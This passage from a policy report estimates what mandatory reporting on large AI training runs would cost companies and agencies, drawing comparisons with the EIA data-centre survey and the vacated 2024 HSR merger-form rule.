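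The EIA is also preparing a compulsory survey of data centres. *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026) describes how the agency announced the survey in response to a request from two senators. The agency first ran voluntary pilots to learn which questions produced good data, asking each site only some of the questions. It planned to finish the pilots by the end of September 2026 and evaluate them before starting the compulsory survey. The request for clearance normally includes an official burden estimate. The pilots delay the first national figures, but they should help the agency avoid asking thousands of sites for data they don't record.

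### A worked example

If ten AI companies each filed four reports a year and spent 100 hours on each report, they would spend 4,000 hours a year in total. At $150 an hour, that would cost $600,000, or $60,000 per company.

The 90-day run on 100,000 chips described earlier takes 216 million chip-hours, which cost $432 million at $2 each. A year of reports from all ten companies would cost about 0.14 per cent of that. The cluster costs $200,000 an hour, so one company's annual reports would cost as much as running it for 18 minutes.

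The hourly rate makes little difference to this comparison. The reports would cost $1 million a year at the patent study's rate of $250 an hour, and $2.3 million at $583, a rate the government has used for executives and lawyers preparing merger notices. The higher figure is about half of 1 per cent of the cost of the run.

### Costs outside the formula

**Legal review.** An estimate that covers only the engineers' time can miss the largest expense. If each report also needed 40 hours from outside lawyers at $1,000 an hour, legal review would add $1.6 million a year for the ten companies. Lawyers could review a chip count quickly, but would spend far longer on a paragraph explaining why a company stopped a run, particularly if the FTC was investigating the company.

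**Agency staff.** The FTC expected the patent study to cost it about $1,033,000, mostly for three years of lawyers' time and 6,000 hours of economists' work. A standing duty needs staff every year, and an agency with too few may collect reports that nobody has time to read. At the FTC's 2014 figure of $174,000 a year for one lawyer, three lawyers would cost $522,000, almost as much as the ten companies' paperwork.

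Keeping 100,000 rented chips idle for a day costs $4.8 million, eight times what the ten companies in the example together spend on paperwork in a year. A rule that made developers wait for officials to acknowledge a notice could therefore cost far more than preparing the notice. Developers could reduce the loss by using the chips for other work while they wait.

Companies sometimes rearrange their business to avoid a reporting threshold. National Law Review's *Analyzing Whether an HSR Filing Is Necessary* describes a medical-device deal whose total payments exceeded the threshold for notifying the government of a merger. The parties allegedly spread the payments over several agreements, treated each one separately, and did not file. Penalties came to $12 million. An AI developer could similarly divide a training run or stop just below 10^26 operations. The government would lose information,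 and the developer might pay lawyers and engineers to design a worse run.

Leaks could cost more than the paperwork, but nobody can estimate their cost well. If there were a 1 per cent chance each year of a leak that cost developers $100 million, the expected loss would be $1 million a year.

Official estimates also tend to be lower than companies' own, as they were for the Line of Business reports in the 1970s. Companies have a reason to exaggerate, while agencies have a reason to estimate low because they want their questions approved. After the first year, officials could ask companies how long the reports had taken and publish the average.

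### The merger-form case

A recent lawsuit tested whether an agency must show that the information it requires is worth what companies spend to provide it. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976, companies planning certain large mergers must notify the FTC and the Justice Department at least 30 days in advance. In 2024 the FTC adopted a much longer notification form, with about 20 new categories of information. Business groups sued, and Judge Jeremy Kernodle of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas struck down the form in a *Memorandum Opinion and Order* on 12 February 2026.

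The government had calculated the added cost with the usual formula. It expected the average filing to take 105 hours instead of 37. At 3,515 filings a year and $583 an hour, the extra 68 hours per filing came to $139.3 million a year. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce thought this was too low. For an earlier, longer draft of the form, it had estimated 242 extra hours per deal, compared with the official estimate of 107. Kernodle did not have to settle the dispute because he found the benefits inadequate even on the government's figures.

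He began with the HSR Act, which lets the FTC require information that is "necessary and appropriate" for judging a merger. The Supreme Court had read a similar phrase in *Michigan v. EPA* (2015) as requiring some attention to cost. The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Texas, went further in a 2023 case about tracking devices on fishing boats, holding that a rule's benefits must at least reasonably outweigh its costs, although an agency does not need a strict calculation.

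The FTC said the new merger notification form would catch harmful mergers and save its staff time. Its lawyers could not name one illegal merger in 46 years that the old form had missed and the new one would have stopped. The agency cited a study of hospital mergers that had led to higher prices, but it had already opened detailed investigations of those mergers, so the old form had given it enough warning. About 92 per cent of notified mergers led to no investigation, but every company notifying a merger would have had to complete the longer form.

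The FTC called the demand for a past example "an insanely lofty standard". The objection was reasonable, because an agency that lacked information may never learn which mergers it should have stopped. But the FTC could have tested the new questions on a sample of old mergers and published the results. It said it had compared information from past investigations, but it did not identify the mergers or the information that had been missing.

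Kernodle also held that the FTC had acted arbitrarily, partly because it had not properly explained why it rejected cheaper alternatives. The agency could already demand more information about suspicious mergers, which cost the companies $4.3 million on average, according to a 2014 report. Only about 3 per cent of mergers receive such demands, so he was not persuaded that relying on them was worse than tripling the cost of every filing.

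The FTC appealed the ruling, arguing that the Chamber had no right to sue and that the judge had applied the wrong test, according to WilmerHale's *A Very Merry [Un]birthday to the New HSR Form* (2026). The Fifth Circuit refused in March to keep the new form in force during the appeal. It later paused the case until 31 December 2026 while the agencies consider a replacement, according to Gibson Dunn's *Fifth Circuit Pauses Appeal of Decision Vacating 2024 HSR Rule* (2026). In November, companies were still using the old form and waiting for a proposed rule, according to National Law Review's *Companies Affected by Massive Mergers*.

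The ruling does not set a requirement for every demand for information. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lacks the phrase "necessary and appropriate", and courts reviewing the Line of Business orders compared the cost with the companies' size, not with the value of the data. The Defense Production Act gives the President more latitude, because it allows him to require reports that are "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion". But the finding of arbitrary conduct did not depend only on the wording of the HSR Act, so an agency that issued a new rule on AI reports could face the same argument under the law that governs federal rulemaking.

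AI reports should be easier to defend than the merger form. In the worked example they cost $600,000 a year, less than half of 1 per cent of the cost the form would have added, and all ten companies would be training the models officials want to know about. The harder part would be proving the benefit of a completely new duty. An office could start by showing how often public estimates had omitted a large run or been wrong about one, and what its testers would have done with earlier notice. It could also follow the merger system's approach by requiring a short notice for every large run and sending detailed questions only when something in a notice justified them.

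### Three designs compared

The table compares the costs of three designs for collecting information on training runs, though cost alone is a weak basis for choosing between them. It assumes $150 an hour for all three. The 845 hours for a study come from the FTC's patent estimate, while the other hours and the numbers of companies are illustrative.

| Design | Work for companies | Cost to companies | Time before the first answers | How current the answers are |
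|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study of nine companies | 845 hours each, once | $1.14 million | 45 days after the orders, or longer with extensions | Current at first, then increasingly out of date |
| Annual survey of 20 companies | 200 hours each a year | $600,000 a year | About a year if clearance takes as long as it did for the patent study | Up to 13 months old on arrival if due each 31 January |
| Notices from ten companies above a compute threshold, with quarterly updates | Three notices of 20 hours and four updates of 100 hours each a year | $690,000 a year | Probably more than a year if an agency has to write a rule | Officials hear before a run starts |

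A study is the quickest design to start because it needs neither clearance nor a new rule. It also lets officials ask for details about contracts and internal decisions that would be too much to request every quarter. But repeating it every year would cost more than either of the other designs, and officials would still miss runs that began and ended between rounds.

Once an agency has clearance, it can survey ten or more companies, so the annual survey can include smaller developers and compute providers. Like any annual report, the survey would help officials set the threshold but would arrive too late to help testers.

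A notice system could be slow to set up, as the Commerce Department's unfinished rule showed. Congress could speed this up by writing the notices' contents and deadlines into a statute, though passing the statute might take longer than making the rule.

Quarterly updates account for most of the notice system's cost, taking 4,000 of its 4,600 hours. If companies needed only ten hours per update to confirm or correct earlier figures, the total would fall to 1,000 hours and the cost to $150,000 a year. Officials would lose some detail about security and testing but would still know which runs were planned.

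Even if companies needed three times as long as the table assumes, the full notice system would cost them about $2.1 million a year, roughly as much as ten hours on the example cluster. Delay therefore matters more than paperwork in choosing between the designs. Delay also depends on the type of question asked. The pharmacy companies could spend two years producing documents because the FTC had asked for so many. Companies would have much less to dispute in a notice that contained only a company's name, a cluster, a compute figure and two dates.
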